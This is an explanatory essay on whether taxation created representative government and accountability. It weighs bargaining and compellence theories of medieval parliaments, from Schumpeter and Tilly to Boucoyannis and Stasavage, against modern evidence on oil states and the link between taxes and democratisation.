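# Taxation and representation: do states need taxpayers to be accountable?

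## The claim that rulers traded power for tax revenue

Fiscal sociology is the study of how public revenue and spending shape states and societies, and vice versa. Its best-known claim is that parliaments arose because rulers gave up some of their power in exchange for tax revenue, since taking money from their subjects by force was slow and expensive. Scholars call this the bargaining model. It implies that a ruler with another source of money has no reason to bargain and can ignore the people.

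American colonists in the 1760s protested against "taxation without representation" because the British Parliament taxed them but they elected none of its members. In *The Third Wave* (1991), a book on the spread of democracy since the 1970s, the political scientist Samuel Huntington reversed the slogan to "no representation without taxation". He was referring to the oil exporters of the Middle East, whose governments rely on oil money and tax lightly. He thought that people who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say in government. States that get most of their income from sources such as oil or foreign aid, rather than from taxing their people, are called rentier states.

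Representation here means a standing institution in which delegates of the ruled take part in decisions on taxes and law. It can exist without universal suffrage, and for most of European history it did. Accountability means that the ruled can make rulers explain themselves and can punish or remove them. An assembly that meets only to grant the king money provides representation but very little accountability.

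People who cite Huntington's phrase often treat three claims as one. The first is that taxation created Europe's representative bodies. The second is that an autocracy that has to tax its people today will come under pressure to become a democracy. The third is that a democracy that stopped depending on taxpayers would not stay democratic. Any of these could be true without the others. Medieval kings may have called parliaments to get money even if no modern dictator has ever lost power over taxes. Oil may keep dictators in power but do little harm to a country that already has courts, parties and regular elections.

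The evidence also differs between origins, transitions and survival. Historians can use charters and tax rolls to argue about how representation began. Researchers can study transitions to democracy statistically, as Michael Ross did using the ratio of tax revenue to government spending, which he reads as the price citizens pay for government. The survival of democracies is the hardest to study because few have ever relied mainly on non-tax income. The classic theories are mostly about origins.

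### From the prince's own income to taxes

The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter gave the standard account in 1918, in an essay called *The Crisis of the Tax State*. The essay, which a Moscow university press has reissued in Russian as Schumpeter (2025), *Кризис налогового государства. Социология империализмов*, draws almost entirely on Germany and Austria. A tax state is Schumpeter's name for a state that lives on taxes taken from a private economy it does not own. Before it came the domain state, in which a prince lived on income from his own property and on customary dues. (Schumpeter does not seem to have used the phrase "domain state" himself, as Mises Wire's *Schumpeter Explains the Origins of the Modern Tax State* points out.)

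A fourteenth-century German prince had more rights than other landowners, but they were rights of the same kind. Most of his income came from the peasants on his own estates. He also earned money from minting coins, holding markets, collecting customs, working mines and running courts. He had no general right to tax. His wars were his private business, and he paid for them himself, except where his vassals owed him military service.

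By about 1500 this no longer worked. Some princes ran their estates badly, but Schumpeter sets that aside, since a better manager could have put it right. The cost of the court mattered more. Old ties between lord and vassal were weakening, and princes gave nobles well-paid posts at court to turn them from unruly neighbours into loyal officers. War mattered most of all. Fiefs had long been hereditary in practice, so the knights who held them felt like independent owners and increasingly failed to turn up and fight. Princes hired mercenaries instead. (Schumpeter is rude about the schoolbook view that gunpowder caused the change. The knights could have learned to shoot.)

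The princes' incomes fell far short of what war against the Ottomans required. The Archbishop-Elector of Cologne had an ordinary income of 110,000 Rhenish guilders a year, and the Elector of Brandenburg had 40,000. The Habsburgs drew 300,000 from their hereditary lands, enough to keep 6,000 foot soldiers or 2,500 war horses for a year. The Ottoman government could send 250,000 men.

The prince borrowed until nobody would lend him any more, then went to the estates, the assemblies of nobles, clergy and towns. He admitted that he had no right to demand anything, and promised that a grant would not weaken their rights and that he would never ask again. Schumpeter thought the letters recording these promises could have become a German counterpart to Magna Carta if development had continued along that line. The prince also argued that the Turkish wars were a "common exigency" and not just his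 own affair, and the estates agreed. For Schumpeter, the state begins with that agreement, because there was now public business distinct from the prince's private business. The agreement also made the promises worthless in the long run, because each new war created another common need.

The estates attached conditions to the taxes they granted. At first a tax bound only the people who had voted for it, and a lord who rode away before the vote owed nothing. The estates did not trust the prince with the money, so they often had their own commissioners spend it, and they kept him out of decisions on how to collect it. By the second half of the sixteenth century they ran a whole tax administration, which in Styria and Carinthia funded education as well as war.

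Schumpeter's account supports a weaker claim than the one people usually take from it. He describes estates of nobles and towns that already had power in their own right before the taxes, and taxation gave them officials and a treasury. The bargain also didn't last. Princes across Europe fought for control of the new tax system. In England the fight ended with the execution of Charles I. Everywhere else, in Schumpeter's account, the prince won, because after the wars of religion he and his soldiers were the only force remaining. His officials then took over what the estates had built. The need for money explains why princes asked the estates for taxes, but not why the English Parliament survived and the Austrian estates lost. Deborah Boucoyannis reverses the order of events. In her compellence model, strong rulers first forced subjects, above all nobles, to attend parliaments and pay taxes,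 and demands for rights followed.

Schumpeter was writing about Austria's war debt, in answer to the sociologist Rudolf Goldscheid. Scholars remember Goldscheid as a creator of fiscal sociology, according to Wasserman's *Eccentric Circles* (2023). Goldscheid wanted the indebted state to own productive capital and live partly on the returns. Schumpeter proposed a one-time levy on wealth to reduce the debt, so that the state could go back to living on taxes. Goldscheid also backed a one-time levy, as Schumpeter acknowledged in a note, but the two men wanted it for different ends. Schumpeter had little hope for state-owned business because he thought the state would have to borrow the capital, had no great talent for running firms, and would probably earn little more than it could get by taxing the same industry. *The Tax State as Source of Perpetual Crisis* (2015) sides with Goldscheid, arguing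 that any mixture of private and collective property produces one fiscal crisis after another.

According to Sturn (2019), Goldscheid argued that a heavily indebted state could not carry out progressive social reform by democratic means, and that income of its own would free it from its creditors. Huntington worried that such income would free a government from its people.

### War, resistance and concessions

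Schumpeter describes estates negotiating with the ruler, while the American sociologist Charles Tilly emphasizes popular resistance. *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (Tilly 1985) compares European rulers to racketeers, who create a danger and then charge for protection from it. A lord who wants to win wars needs men, food and money, and he takes them from the population he controls. To do so he has to break or buy off his local rivals and set up tax offices, courts and police. Ordinary people resist, and where they resist hard enough, the ruler makes concessions such as guarantees of rights, representative institutions and courts of appeal, which limit what he and his successors can do later.

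Nobody in this sequence sets out to build a nation state, let alone a parliament. The poor also achieve little on their own. Tilly notes that rebels under the Tudors changed English institutions much less than the revolution of 1640 did, because much of the gentry had by then joined the opposition to Charles I.

Rulers were under heavy pressure to raise money. Until the sixteenth century the English expected their kings to live off royal property, as in Schumpeter's account of the domain, and to levy taxes only for war. In France, Francis I borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris in 1522, at 12.5 percent, to fight Charles V. The royal debt reached 300 million francs by 1595 and about 3 billion by 1715, or some eighteen years of royal revenue. Lenders could make trouble for a king, as taxpayers could. The crown's failure to pay what it owed on its Paris bonds helped turn the city's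 bourgeoisie against it in the Fronde, the revolts of the mid-seventeenth century.

Results varied by region. Tilly's later book, *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), contrasts places rich in capital with places where rulers relied on coercion. In the Dutch Republic and the Italian city-states, rulers could hire soldiers with money that merchants lent or paid in tax. They had to keep the merchants content, and they needed few officials. Brandenburg-Prussia and Russia had fewer cities and less cash, so rulers there took men and grain from the countryside, working with landlords and using a large apparatus of force. England and France combined the two methods.

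Much of this contrast is already in the 1985 essay. Prussia tried to match the armies of bigger neighbours from a small base, and the effort militarised and bureaucratised much of German life. Holland raised high taxes with a very small fiscal apparatus. But even in Holland and Venice, where bargaining worked best, it produced government by rich merchants, which Tilly called "oligarchies of the protected classes".

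Tilly ends with the states that emerged from decolonisation. His point about them is narrower than Huntington's, since it concerns armies and only indirectly revenue. European rulers built their forces through long struggles with their own subjects, which left the rulers bound by courts, assemblies and creditors. Many newer states got weapons and military training from a foreign patron, in return for commodities or an alliance, "without the same internal forging of mutual constraints". The patron often guaranteed their borders too. Before the twentieth century, a state that put little effort into war was likely to disappear, but a client of the United States or the Soviet Union could survive.

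Tilly argues that people's control over their rulers depends on whether the rulers need them for the means of force, which include money. On this argument, a government could tax its people heavily and still escape their control if its army came from abroad. Huntington's slogan does not allow for this case.

Tilly says that his essay offers "few illustrations and no evidence worthy of the name". He does not count the revolts that won nothing, and Schumpeter's account suggests there were many defeats. The essay is best read as a hypothesis about why rulers made concessions when they did.

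### What limits a ruler who wants revenue

Margaret Levi, an American political scientist, examined the problem from the ruler's side in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988). In her theory of predatory rule, she assumed that rulers try to get as much revenue as they can, whether for palaces, wars or schools, and then asked what stops them.

How much a ruler takes in tax depends partly on his bargaining power. A king who depends on his barons for soldiers cannot take whatever he likes from them. It also depends on transaction costs, which are the costs of negotiating a tax, finding out what people own, collecting the money and catching those who cheat. The ruler's time horizon matters too, because a king who expects to lose his throne next year will take all he can, while one who expects to pass it to his son has a reason to leave farmers enough seed for the next harvest.

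A ruler under these limits may do better by seeking taxpayers' cooperation than by taking their money by force. Levi calls this cooperation quasi-voluntary compliance, in which people choose to pay on the understanding that those who do not are punished. In *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, Levi (2019) writes that these people are legally required to pay but do so out of confidence in the government and a sense of obligation. They judge a government by whether it keeps its promises, whether its procedures are fair by the standards of the time, and whether it can and will punish free-riders, who benefit from taxes without paying them. The punishment has to be real because people do not want to pay while others evade. If most people pay willingly, the ruler needs to pursue only a few.

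Levi used this claim to compare England and France. English kings needed general taxes from lords, knights and towns, who could act together in one Parliament, so the kings had to make concessions that French kings could avoid. French kings could deal with provinces one at a time, and they exempted most nobles from the main direct tax, which gave the people best able to organise against it little reason to do so.

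Levi argues that although Parliament began as a sign of royal weakness, it made the English crown better at taxing. It was a single place to agree on a tax, and taxpayers there could see that others were paying too. The French king conceded less, and as a result his taxes were costly to collect and widely evaded.

Figures that Tilly reports fit this claim. Britain took 15 percent of national income in tax before its wars with Napoleon pushed the share to 24 percent, nearly three times what France took. But consent may not explain the difference. Tilly points out that Britain drew more of its revenue from customs and excise, which were cheaper to collect than land or poll taxes. A country with many ports and a lot of trade might have collected more than France under any constitution.

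If Levi is right, a ruler who gives up power over taxation need not end up poorer, or weaker against foreign enemies. That makes the trade much more plausible, but it also raises the question of why so few kings made it willingly. Part of the reason may be that the king loses power immediately, while much of the extra revenue goes to his heirs.

### Whose consent is worth buying

*A note on taxation, development, and representative government* (Bates and Lien, 1985) uses a formal model, inspired by the rise of parliaments in Western Europe, to explain whom rulers bargain with. In the model, governments that need revenue may defer to the policy preferences of the people they tax, to make them more willing to pay. Citizens get better terms the more mobile their assets are. Mobile assets, such as trade goods, are those the owner can move or hide from the tax collector. Land is the standard example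 of an immobile asset.

Suppose landowners and merchants each hold wealth of 100, and the tax rate is 20 percent. The landowners cannot hide their fields, so they pay 20 whatever the ruler does. If the ruler ignores the merchants, they hide 60 percent of their goods, and the tax on the remaining 40 brings in 8. If he gives them the policies they want, such as a navy to protect their ships, they hide only 10 percent, and the tax on the remaining 90 brings in 18.

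Pleasing the merchants is therefore worth 10 to the ruler, and he will do it as long as it costs him less than that. Pleasing the landowners is worth nothing to him, so if the two groups want opposite things, he sides with the merchants.

If the tax rate is *t*, wealth is *W* and the hidden share of wealth is *h*, revenue is *t* × *W* × (1 − *h*). The value of a concession is *t* × *W* times the reduction in *h* it causes. For the merchants, that is 0.2 × 100 × 0.5, or 10. For the landowners, it is zero however much land they own, because a concession doesn't reduce *h*.

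In this example, the merchants gain influence because they can stop paying tax. The landowners can't, so they get nothing in return for their tax, even though they pay more than the merchants (20 against 18). "No representation without taxation" is therefore a loose summary of the model at best.

Whether merchants are the ones who can stop paying depends on geography, because their wealth is much less mobile in a narrow channel than on an open coast. Tilly, following the historian Gabriel Ardant, says that trade was generally cheaper to tax than land, especially where large flows of goods passed a few checkpoints. Denmark, at the entrance to the Baltic, could charge the ships going through. If the ruler in the illustration posts guards at a strait, so that ignored merchants can hide only 15 percent, they pay 17 if ignored and 18 if favoured, and their goodwill is worth only 1.

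The English Parliament is also awkward for the model because it was full of landowners, who on a simple reading should have had the least say. Part of the explanation is that medieval English taxes fell largely on movable goods such as livestock and grain, which a landowner could hide or undervalue. Landowners also had armed followers, so they could refuse to pay without hiding anything. The model covers tax evasion but leaves out force, which is where Tilly's version starts.

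If the same ruler received 200 a year from an oil field, the merchants' cooperation would still be worth 10, and a ruler who simply wanted as much money as possible would still make the concession. To conclude that he would now ignore them, as the rentier argument does, we have to assume that another 10 matters less to a rich ruler than to a desperate one, and that he would rather keep his power than gain that 10. This is plausible, and Bates and Lien do start from a need for revenue, but some rulers of oil states have seemed to want more money no matter how much they had.

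In *Democratic spillovers*, Silve concludes from this line of work that democratisation happened only when representative bodies spoke for the owners of the more mobile asset. In Latin America, by contrast, concentrated wealth helped large owners capture regulation through informal ties to government.

Bates and Lien say that the model gives insight into "both the origins and the limitations of political democracy". One severe limitation is that the bargain gives a voice only to people whose money is hard to take. Schumpeter reports that in Austria from 1518, lords could pass part of a tax on to their peasants, but the lords kept the seats in the assembly. He adds that the peasants were harshly repressed throughout the period when the estates were at their freest. Similarly, a modern employee whose employer deducts income tax before paying the wage can hide almost no income, and so has almost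 nothing to bargain with as a taxpayer. That employee usually has a vote, but the tax bargain alone cannot explain why. Strikes, riots and the state's need for soldiers are more likely explanations, because they let people withhold something other than money.

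## The case that strong states compelled representation first

The evidence for the compellence model comes mainly from England, as does most of the evidence for the bargaining model. In *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*, Boucoyannis (2015) argues that the English crown was unusually good at taking money from its subjects before it had a Parliament, and that people demanded a say because they were already paying.

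She accepts that medieval rulers and subjects haggled over taxes. But they did so all over Europe, and lasting national assemblies were rare, so something else has to explain why England's survived.

### From Magna Carta to the Parliament of 1295

The crown's strength came from land and courts. Every English landholder held his land from the king, directly or through a lord, and owed payments and service for it. Henry II, king from 1154, built up the royal courts that settled disputes over that land. King John then used the system to raise money on a scale the barons had never seen. Boucoyannis estimates that, after adjusting for inflation, he took more than six times as much between 1199 and 1216 as the crown had taken in an earlier thirty-year period.

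The barons who won Magna Carta from King John in 1215 rebelled because he had been taking too much for almost two decades, which a weak king could not have done. In the familiar story, John granted them rights in exchange for money he needed after losing a war in France. But only two of the charter's 63 articles concern taxation, and later reissues left both out. Most of the others deal with courts, property and administration, and none contains a demand for a parliament.

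Later kings did confirm the charter in return for taxes, and by 1400 Parliament had asked them to do so forty times. If this was a bargain, taxpayers got little from it, since a king could break the promise and then sell it again. In 1297 Edward I promised to seek "common assent" for future levies and gave up a hated tax on wool, but by 1303 the wool tax was back. Earlier, in 1290, when he asked for £110,000, the largest tax of his reign, Parliament demanded that he expel the Jews from England, and he did. Historians often treat the expulsion as a sign of the Commons' growing power. Boucoyannis thinks Edward lost almost nothing by it, because the crown had already taxed Jewish lenders into poverty.

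The reign of Henry III, between John and Edward, fits her account less well. The barons refused all ten of the taxes he asked for between 1237 and 1258. She explains that he had already drawn large sums from sheriffs, courts, requisitions and taxes on Jews, and that the barons told him he had money left. That may be so, but he was hardly compelling the barons, and he looks much weaker when asking for a general tax than he does as a landlord and judge.

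### Attendance as a duty

For the Parliament of 1295, the king commanded counties and towns to send delegates with full power to bind the people who had chosen them, so that no business would stay unfinished "for defect of this power". This arrangement came from Roman law, where a client gave an agent authority to act for him in court and had to accept whatever the agent agreed to. It helped the king because a town could no longer refuse a tax by claiming that its delegate had exceeded his instructions.

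Royal sheriffs ran the elections, probably about 640 of them between 1313 and 1316, through the same process used to choose jurors. Communities paid their delegates' expenses, which for a knight could be twice the daily wage for military service. Few of the early delegates served again. Re-election became more common from the 1310s, as Parliament gained power, and by the early 1400s so many outsiders wanted seats that new laws barred non-residents. This is some of Boucoyannis's best evidence, since attendance became a privilege only after Parliament had taken shape.

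The Commons, the delegates of towns and counties, also joined Parliament late. They attended six of the fifty parliaments between 1258 and 1286, and became a permanent part of Parliament only after 1327. Before then, Parliament was mainly a meeting between the king and his nobles.

Simon de Montfort, who led the barons against Henry III, had a large part in introducing elected county representatives in England, which is awkward for the theory that strong states compelled representation. He summoned elected knights to speak for the counties in 1261, when the barons had the upper hand. Boucoyannis replies that there was nothing special about elected delegates, since towns in León had sent them since the late 1180s and towns in Catalonia and Aragon since 1214. She argues that the English ones lasted because of the royal courts and because the crown recovered its power after Montfort's death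 in 1265. Royal power may therefore be a better explanation of why the practice survived than of who started it.

### Why the nobles' burden mattered

Bates and Lien's model gives merchants the most influence, but Boucoyannis doubts that medieval merchants had the resources or the power to restrain a king. The nobles did, but a noble who paid nothing had little reason to travel to an assembly and argue about taxes. Without the nobles, the towns would face the king alone and eventually lose. This happened in Castile, where the crown could not tax the nobility, the national assembly consisted mostly of towns, and the monarchy became absolute. In England the crown could tax the nobles, so they had a reason to attend and to act together.

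To measure the crown's reach, Boucoyannis collected information on 317 English nobles active between 1200 and 1350. In *Medieval Institutions*, a summary of her later research, she reports that the crown confiscated land from at least 44 percent of them before Parliament emerged.

"Taxation" is a loose word for burdens like these. Her policy brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, *History Teaches That Taxing the Wealthy Gives Them a Stake*, gives the example of the Earl of Cornwall, probably the richest layman in England in the 1290s after the king. On an income of three or four thousand pounds a year, he paid £10 towards a tax on movable goods but lent the crown more than £18,000, which made him more an unwilling lender than a taxpayer. When he died childless, the crown took his entire estate. Magnates who had lent on this scale wanted Parliament to grant taxes because taxes funded the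 repayments.

Compulsion also had limits. In *Power over the most Powerful*, an essay for the University of Oxford, Boucoyannis accepts that at most a third of the nobles summoned by English kings attended. But she argues that this was still more nobles than attended in France, which had about three times as many people, although French attendance records are very sparse.

Boucoyannis's *Kings as Judges* (2021) puts more weight on courts than on taxes. Wars and the taxes that paid for them came at irregular intervals, whereas people wanted justice all the time. The English Parliament was the king's high court. It heard petitions from across the country, and nobles had to help judge them. By her count, taxation accounts for at most a third of meetings before 1350, and for only 15 percent in the two decades before 1295. When the king did need money, the people he had to ask were already at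 Parliament. In Paris the equivalent court, the Parlement, relied on paid officials because powerful nobles ignored the French king's orders. He had to create a separate assembly for taxes, the Estates-General, which met only occasionally.

If she is right, the king's need for taxes gave Parliament something to bargain with, but Parliament kept meeting because of the demand for justice.

### France, where subjects bargained harder

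French kings asked for consent more often than English kings did, if we count meetings with only the nobles or only the towns. French subjects also bargained harder. Delegates often came without full powers and said they had to go home to consult. Assemblies refused to pay for a war that was only threatened, insisted that tax collection stop when the fighting stopped, and sometimes got their money back.

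In 1355, with France facing attack, the Estates-General offered to fund the defence in return for regular meetings, a role in government, control over collecting and spending the tax, and higher payments from nobles than from rich commoners. This was almost exactly the deal the bargaining model describes, and it collapsed because the nobles did not comply. The Estates-General did not meet between 1614 and 1789, although strong provincial assemblies survived in Brittany, Burgundy and Languedoc.

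Levi explained the same contrast by saying that French kings could deal with the provinces one at a time. Boucoyannis argues that they had to, because they were too weak to bring everyone to one place and hold them to what they agreed there.

Consent did not keep taxes low, either. The historians Philip Hoffman and Kathryn Norberg showed in *Fiscal Crises, Liberty, and Representative Government, 1450–1789* (1994) that representative governments raised more tax than absolute monarchies. Boucoyannis extends the pattern back to the Middle Ages. She cites the historian Joseph Strayer, who wrote that in the 1290s England could match France "pound for pound" with a small fraction of France's wealth. By her own later figures, English taxation was two to three times the French level even before Parliament emerged.

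Levi also expected Parliament to bring in more money, so her account and Boucoyannis's both predict high English taxes after 1295. Hoffman and Norberg's finding is therefore consistent with either account. Only high taxes before Parliament would favour Boucoyannis's, so her argument depends heavily on her figures for the twelfth and early thirteenth centuries.

### The American colonies

Boucoyannis points out that the American Revolution, which gave the bargaining model its slogan, produced no bargain. When Britain demanded taxes and the colonists demanded representation in return, the two sides went to war. American representative government grew out of assemblies that the colonies already had.

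Stasavage (2020), in *The Decline and Rise of Democracy*, traces those assemblies to weak rulers, which does not support her argument. The companies that founded the colonies tried to run them from the top down. But land was plentiful and labour scarce, so settlers who disliked the terms could move away, and the companies had little force to stop them. The companies began to share power, and Virginia's first assembly met at Jamestown in 1619. Enslaved Africans, who could not move away, got no share of that power.

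### Rulers who knew too little

Stasavage finds government by consent in many parts of the world, from the Huron of North America to pre-Islamic Arabia, and generally where rulers were weak. One reason is that a ruler who does not know what his subjects produce may ask for too little and lose revenue, or ask for too much and provoke a revolt. A council gives him this information and helps him govern. He needs it much less if he has officials who can survey the fields and grade the soil. Ahmed and Stasavage tested this idea in *Origins of Early Democracy* (2020) on a sample of societies from around the world, comparing places where the quality of farmland varied a lot over short distances with places where it did not.

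Europe's kings were very weak when measured by the share of output they collected in tax. Stasavage estimates that the kings of England and France each collected about 1 percent of their country's output around 1300. Song China had collected about 10 percent in 1086, and the Abbasid caliphs about 7 percent in Iraq in 850. Even King John, notorious for his exactions, took about 1 percent in most years, and roughly triple that just before the revolt of 1215. No English king could sustain 3 percent until late in Henry VIII's reign.

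The English crown that Boucoyannis calls strong was strong compared with France's but weak compared with China's. Stasavage and Boucoyannis are partly answering different questions, because Stasavage asks why Europe had assemblies when China did not, while Boucoyannis asks why England's outlasted those of its neighbours. A king may have to be weak before he seeks consent at all, but he may also need to be fairly strong to obtain it through a single assembly.

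Stasavage comes close to arguing that strong states compelled representation first. He thinks the real English novelty was that delegates came without binding instructions, and he attributes this to the power of the crown. But the Dutch Republic makes it hard to argue that binding instructions make a national assembly unworkable. Dutch towns closely controlled their deputies and could opt out of decisions, yet the system worked, though slowly, because the towns were close together and easy to reach by water.

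Other evidence supports the older explanation of parliaments, based on war and money. In *Window of Opportunity*, Cox, Dincecco and Onorato (2023) studied 44 medieval monarchies and found that parliaments appeared only after a country had self-governing towns. These towns collected taxes, so the king needed their cooperation. A country that averaged one conflict a year over 25 years was 5.6 percentage points more likely to get its first parliament in any given year than a country that never fought.

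They date a parliament from the year townsmen first joined a council with power over taxes, which gives 1265 for England and 1302 for France. By this measure, the French assembly succeeded as much as the English one, so the study can explain how parliaments started but not why so few lasted. In an earlier version, *War, Trade, and the Roots of Representative Governance* (2021), the same three authors agree with Boucoyannis that a ruler could be too weak to get a parliament. The towns of Milan, for instance, were strong enough to resist their duke's attempts to set one up.

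### A model of war and power-sharing

In *A Theory of External Wars and European Parliaments*, Kenkel and Paine (2023) work out when a ruler who needs money for defence would accept a parliament to get it. Three conditions must all hold. The ruler must want the money enough to give up some power and wealth for it. The elite, meaning the people with wealth to tax, must be ready to refuse money to an unchecked ruler, since otherwise she could get it without conceding anything. They must also be willing to fund a ruler whom a parliament restrains, since otherwise the concession would bring her nothing.

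The argument depends on the danger of invasion. Let θ be the strength of the enemy and Δ the improvement in defence that the tax can buy. The country survives with probability 1/(1+θ) if nobody spends the money on defence, and (1+Δ)/(1+Δ+θ) if the ruler does. With Δ = 1, spending raises the chance of survival from 67 to 80 percent when θ = 0.5, and from 20 to 33 percent when θ = 4.

The extra protection raises the country's chance of survival by 13 percentage points under either threat, but this makes survival 1.2 times as likely under the mild threat and 1.67 times as likely under the grave one. That ratio determines how much defence is worth to people who will lose everything if the country falls. For landowners, the extra protection is worth up to 17 percent of their wealth under the mild threat and up to 40 percent under the grave one.

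Suppose a country's wealth is 100, and landowners hold 60 and the ruler holds 40. The ruler asks for a tax of 10. A parliament would force her to spend the tax on defence and would also shift another 5 from her to the landowners.

Under the mild threat, an unchecked ruler does slightly better by pocketing the tax (67 percent of 50, or 33) than by spending it on defence (80 percent of 40, or 32). The landowners can see this, so they refuse to pay. With a parliament, paying is worth 44 to them and refusing 43, so they pay. The ruler then expects 28, against 27 if she rules alone and gets no tax, so she accepts the parliament.

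Under the grave threat, the ruler would spend the money on defence without being forced to, because defending the country is worth 13 to her and pocketing the money only 10. The landowners cannot move their fields, and they pay because paying is worth 17 to them and refusing only 12. She therefore has no reason to offer them a parliament.

Now suppose the wealth belongs to merchants, who can leave and take half of it with them. Under the mild threat, they stay if there is a parliament, because staying and paying taxes is worth 44 to them and leaving is worth 32.5. Under the grave threat, they leave even if there is a parliament, because staying is worth only 18. Grave danger therefore works against parliaments whether the rich own land or goods, but for opposite reasons.

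Kenkel and Paine use this to explain several cases. During the Hundred Years' War, French landowners paid heavy taxes because they badly needed protection from the English. The Estates-General approved a large tax in 1439, and Charles VII kept levying it without calling the assembly again. German merchants effectively left by forming the Hanseatic League, a trading alliance of towns that protected their goods better than the local princes could. England was an island and had less to fear from invasion. Its kings often wanted money for conquests abroad, and Parliament could safely refuse. Charles I asked Parliament for money five times between 1625 and 1629 and got it twice.

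Kenkel and Paine's account of France is nearly the reverse of Boucoyannis's. She thinks the national assembly failed because the king's subjects were too strong, while they think it failed because the subjects were too frightened to hold out. Their model also treats the elite as a single actor that can accept or refuse a tax, whereas Boucoyannis is trying to explain how scattered nobles and towns came to act as one.

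### What the records could still settle

Boucoyannis accepts that bargaining mattered once Parliament existed, because it helped to preserve old rights and extend them to more people. Her opponents accept that kings sometimes ordered reluctant subjects to attend. The two sides still disagree about whether the English crown was strong or weak when Parliament took shape, and whether heavy demands on the nobles came before Parliament.

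Stasavage and Strayer cannot both be right about how much of England's output Edward I collected. According to Stasavage, his share around 1300 was only slightly larger than the French king's. But if England raised as much revenue as France with less than a quarter of the wealth, as Strayer wrote, its share should have been more than four times as large. Some of the gap may come from comparing war years with peaceful ones, or from what each scholar counts as revenue. A full set of accounts for both crowns, with loans, fines and confiscations listed separately from taxes, would show how much of the gap remains after correcting for these differences. The accounts from before 1215 matter most. *War and the Rise of Parliaments*, by De Magalhaes and Giovannoni, assembles yearly records of parliaments and battles for England, France, Castile and Portugal, but these begin in 1350, when the English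 Parliament was already well established.

Attendance lists could test the theory's claim about nobles. If burdens brought them to Parliament, those who had lost land or lent heavily should have attended more often than equally rich neighbours whom the crown had left alone. For France, the best evidence would be tax receipts by province during the Hundred Years' War. If provinces near the English armies paid and safer ones withheld payment, fear of invasion explains the revenue, as Kenkel and Paine suppose. If payment depended on how far the king's courts and officials reached, Boucoyannis has the better explanation.

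## What modern evidence shows about taxes and accountability

The evidence on medieval parliaments is limited to a small number of kings and incomplete accounts, but budget figures exist for most of the world in the late twentieth century. Ross (2004) used them in *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?* to test whether taxes made governments more democratic in 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's level of democracy on a 10-point scale and looked for changes three, five and ten years later.

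He tested two versions of the claim. The first is that people object to taxes as such, so taxes as a share of GDP should matter. The second is that they object to paying a lot and getting little for it, so the ratio of taxes to spending, which he calls the price of government, should matter.

Indonesia under Suharto, who ruled until 1998, shows how the two measures can differ. His government took a modest share of national income in tax, but it also spent little, so taxes covered most of its spending. Indonesians were therefore lightly taxed relative to national income but heavily taxed relative to what the government spent. The second measure can also rise without any new tax, if the government cuts spending. In May 1998, during a financial crisis, Suharto cut fuel subsidies. Riots followed, and he resigned within three weeks.

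The ratio of taxes to government spending predicted democratisation, but taxes as a share of GDP did not. The ratio's coefficients were 0.45 after three years, 1.02 after five and 2.22 after ten. If taxes cover 80 percent of spending in one country and 60 percent in another that is otherwise the same, the first should score about 0.1 points higher on the democracy scale after three years and 0.4 points higher after ten. A difference of one standard deviation, a fairly ordinary gap between countries, corresponded to up to 0.48 points, which is about a twentieth of the scale and far too little to turn a dictatorship into a democracy.

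The ratio of taxes to spending is also hard to interpret. Governments cover the rest of their spending with other income, such as oil or aid, or by borrowing. When either rises, the ratio falls, even if nobody's tax bill changes. A high ratio may mean that people feel overcharged, or only that the ruler has no other money. It may also mean that a crisis has forced the government to cut spending, and a crisis like Indonesia's can bring down a dictator however much he taxes.

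Ross's data are observational, and he reports no country fixed effects, which would compare each country only with itself in other years. Without them, any lasting difference between countries, such as a tradition of independent courts, can look like an effect of taxes. He did control for each country's initial democracy score, but a score from ten years ago removes less of this problem than one from three years ago. The growing coefficients may therefore partly reflect lasting differences rather than slow political change.

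We can also use his figures to test Huntington's explanation of oil states. If oil protects dictators by letting them leave people untaxed, its effect should be much smaller when we compare countries with similar taxes, but it stays about the same. At five years, oil's coefficient is about −0.034 without the tax variables, and −0.037 and −0.033 in the versions that include them. The lack of taxes is therefore probably not the main way oil protects dictators. Oil also pays for police, public jobs and cheap fuel, which help a ruler whether or not he taxes people.

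This comparison has its own problems. Many countries lack tax data, so the samples differ. An oil state that taxes as heavily as its neighbours without oil is also probably unusual in other ways, such as having very capable officials. Holding taxes equal can therefore mean comparing countries that are not alike.

### Kuwait, Qatar, Jordan and Norway

Before oil, the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar depended on merchants, who paid customs duties and taxes on the pearl trade. In 1938 Kuwait's merchants forced the ruler to accept an elected council, though he dissolved it after six months. When the oil money came, the rulers of both countries stopped taxing the merchants and let them grow rich, and the merchants gave up their political role. Bates and Lien's model would predict this, since the merchants no longer had any revenue to withhold.

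But Kuwait later had the most assertive parliament in the Gulf, though Kuwaitis paid no income tax throughout. It first met in 1963, when oil already paid for nearly all government spending. With some interruptions, it questioned ministers and forced cabinets to resign until the emir suspended it in 2024. The ruler who allowed it probably wanted his people's support against Iraq, which claimed the country, and that explanation is closer to Tilly's argument about war than to any argument about taxes.

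As aid from richer Arab states shrank, Jordan had to raise its taxes from 13 percent of GDP in 1987 to 24 percent in 1992. In April 1989 riots broke out after the government raised fuel prices, and in November the king held the first general election in 22 years. This is one of the best modern cases for the bargaining model, but the timing is a little awkward because only two years of the tax rise came before the election. The rioters were angry about prices rather than taxes, although higher fuel prices do raise the price of government in Ross's sense. The king also gave up fairly little power. He kept appointing prime ministers, and in 1993 he changed the voting rules in a way that hurt the Islamist opposition.

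Norway is the usual counterexample. Norwegian women won the vote in 1913, and oil companies found the first large field in Norwegian waters in 1969, so the country had parties, courts and a free press long before it had oil. It has remained a democracy, but Norwegians still pay some of the highest taxes in the world. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can receive a great deal of oil money safely, but not that it can do without taxpayers.

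### Later tests across countries

Oil raises a country's GDP, and rich countries are usually democratic. Controlling for GDP therefore means comparing Saudi Arabia with countries like Denmark, which makes oil appear to reduce accountability. In 2005 the political scientist Michael Herb removed resource wealth from GDP, so that oil states were compared with poorer countries. Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2014) note in *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy* that the negative link between oil and accountability then disappeared. Herb attributed only a modest role to taxation.

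Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that many oil states might have been autocracies even without oil. Using data going back to 1800, they compared countries with themselves over time and found no systematic tendency for oil to favour autocracy.

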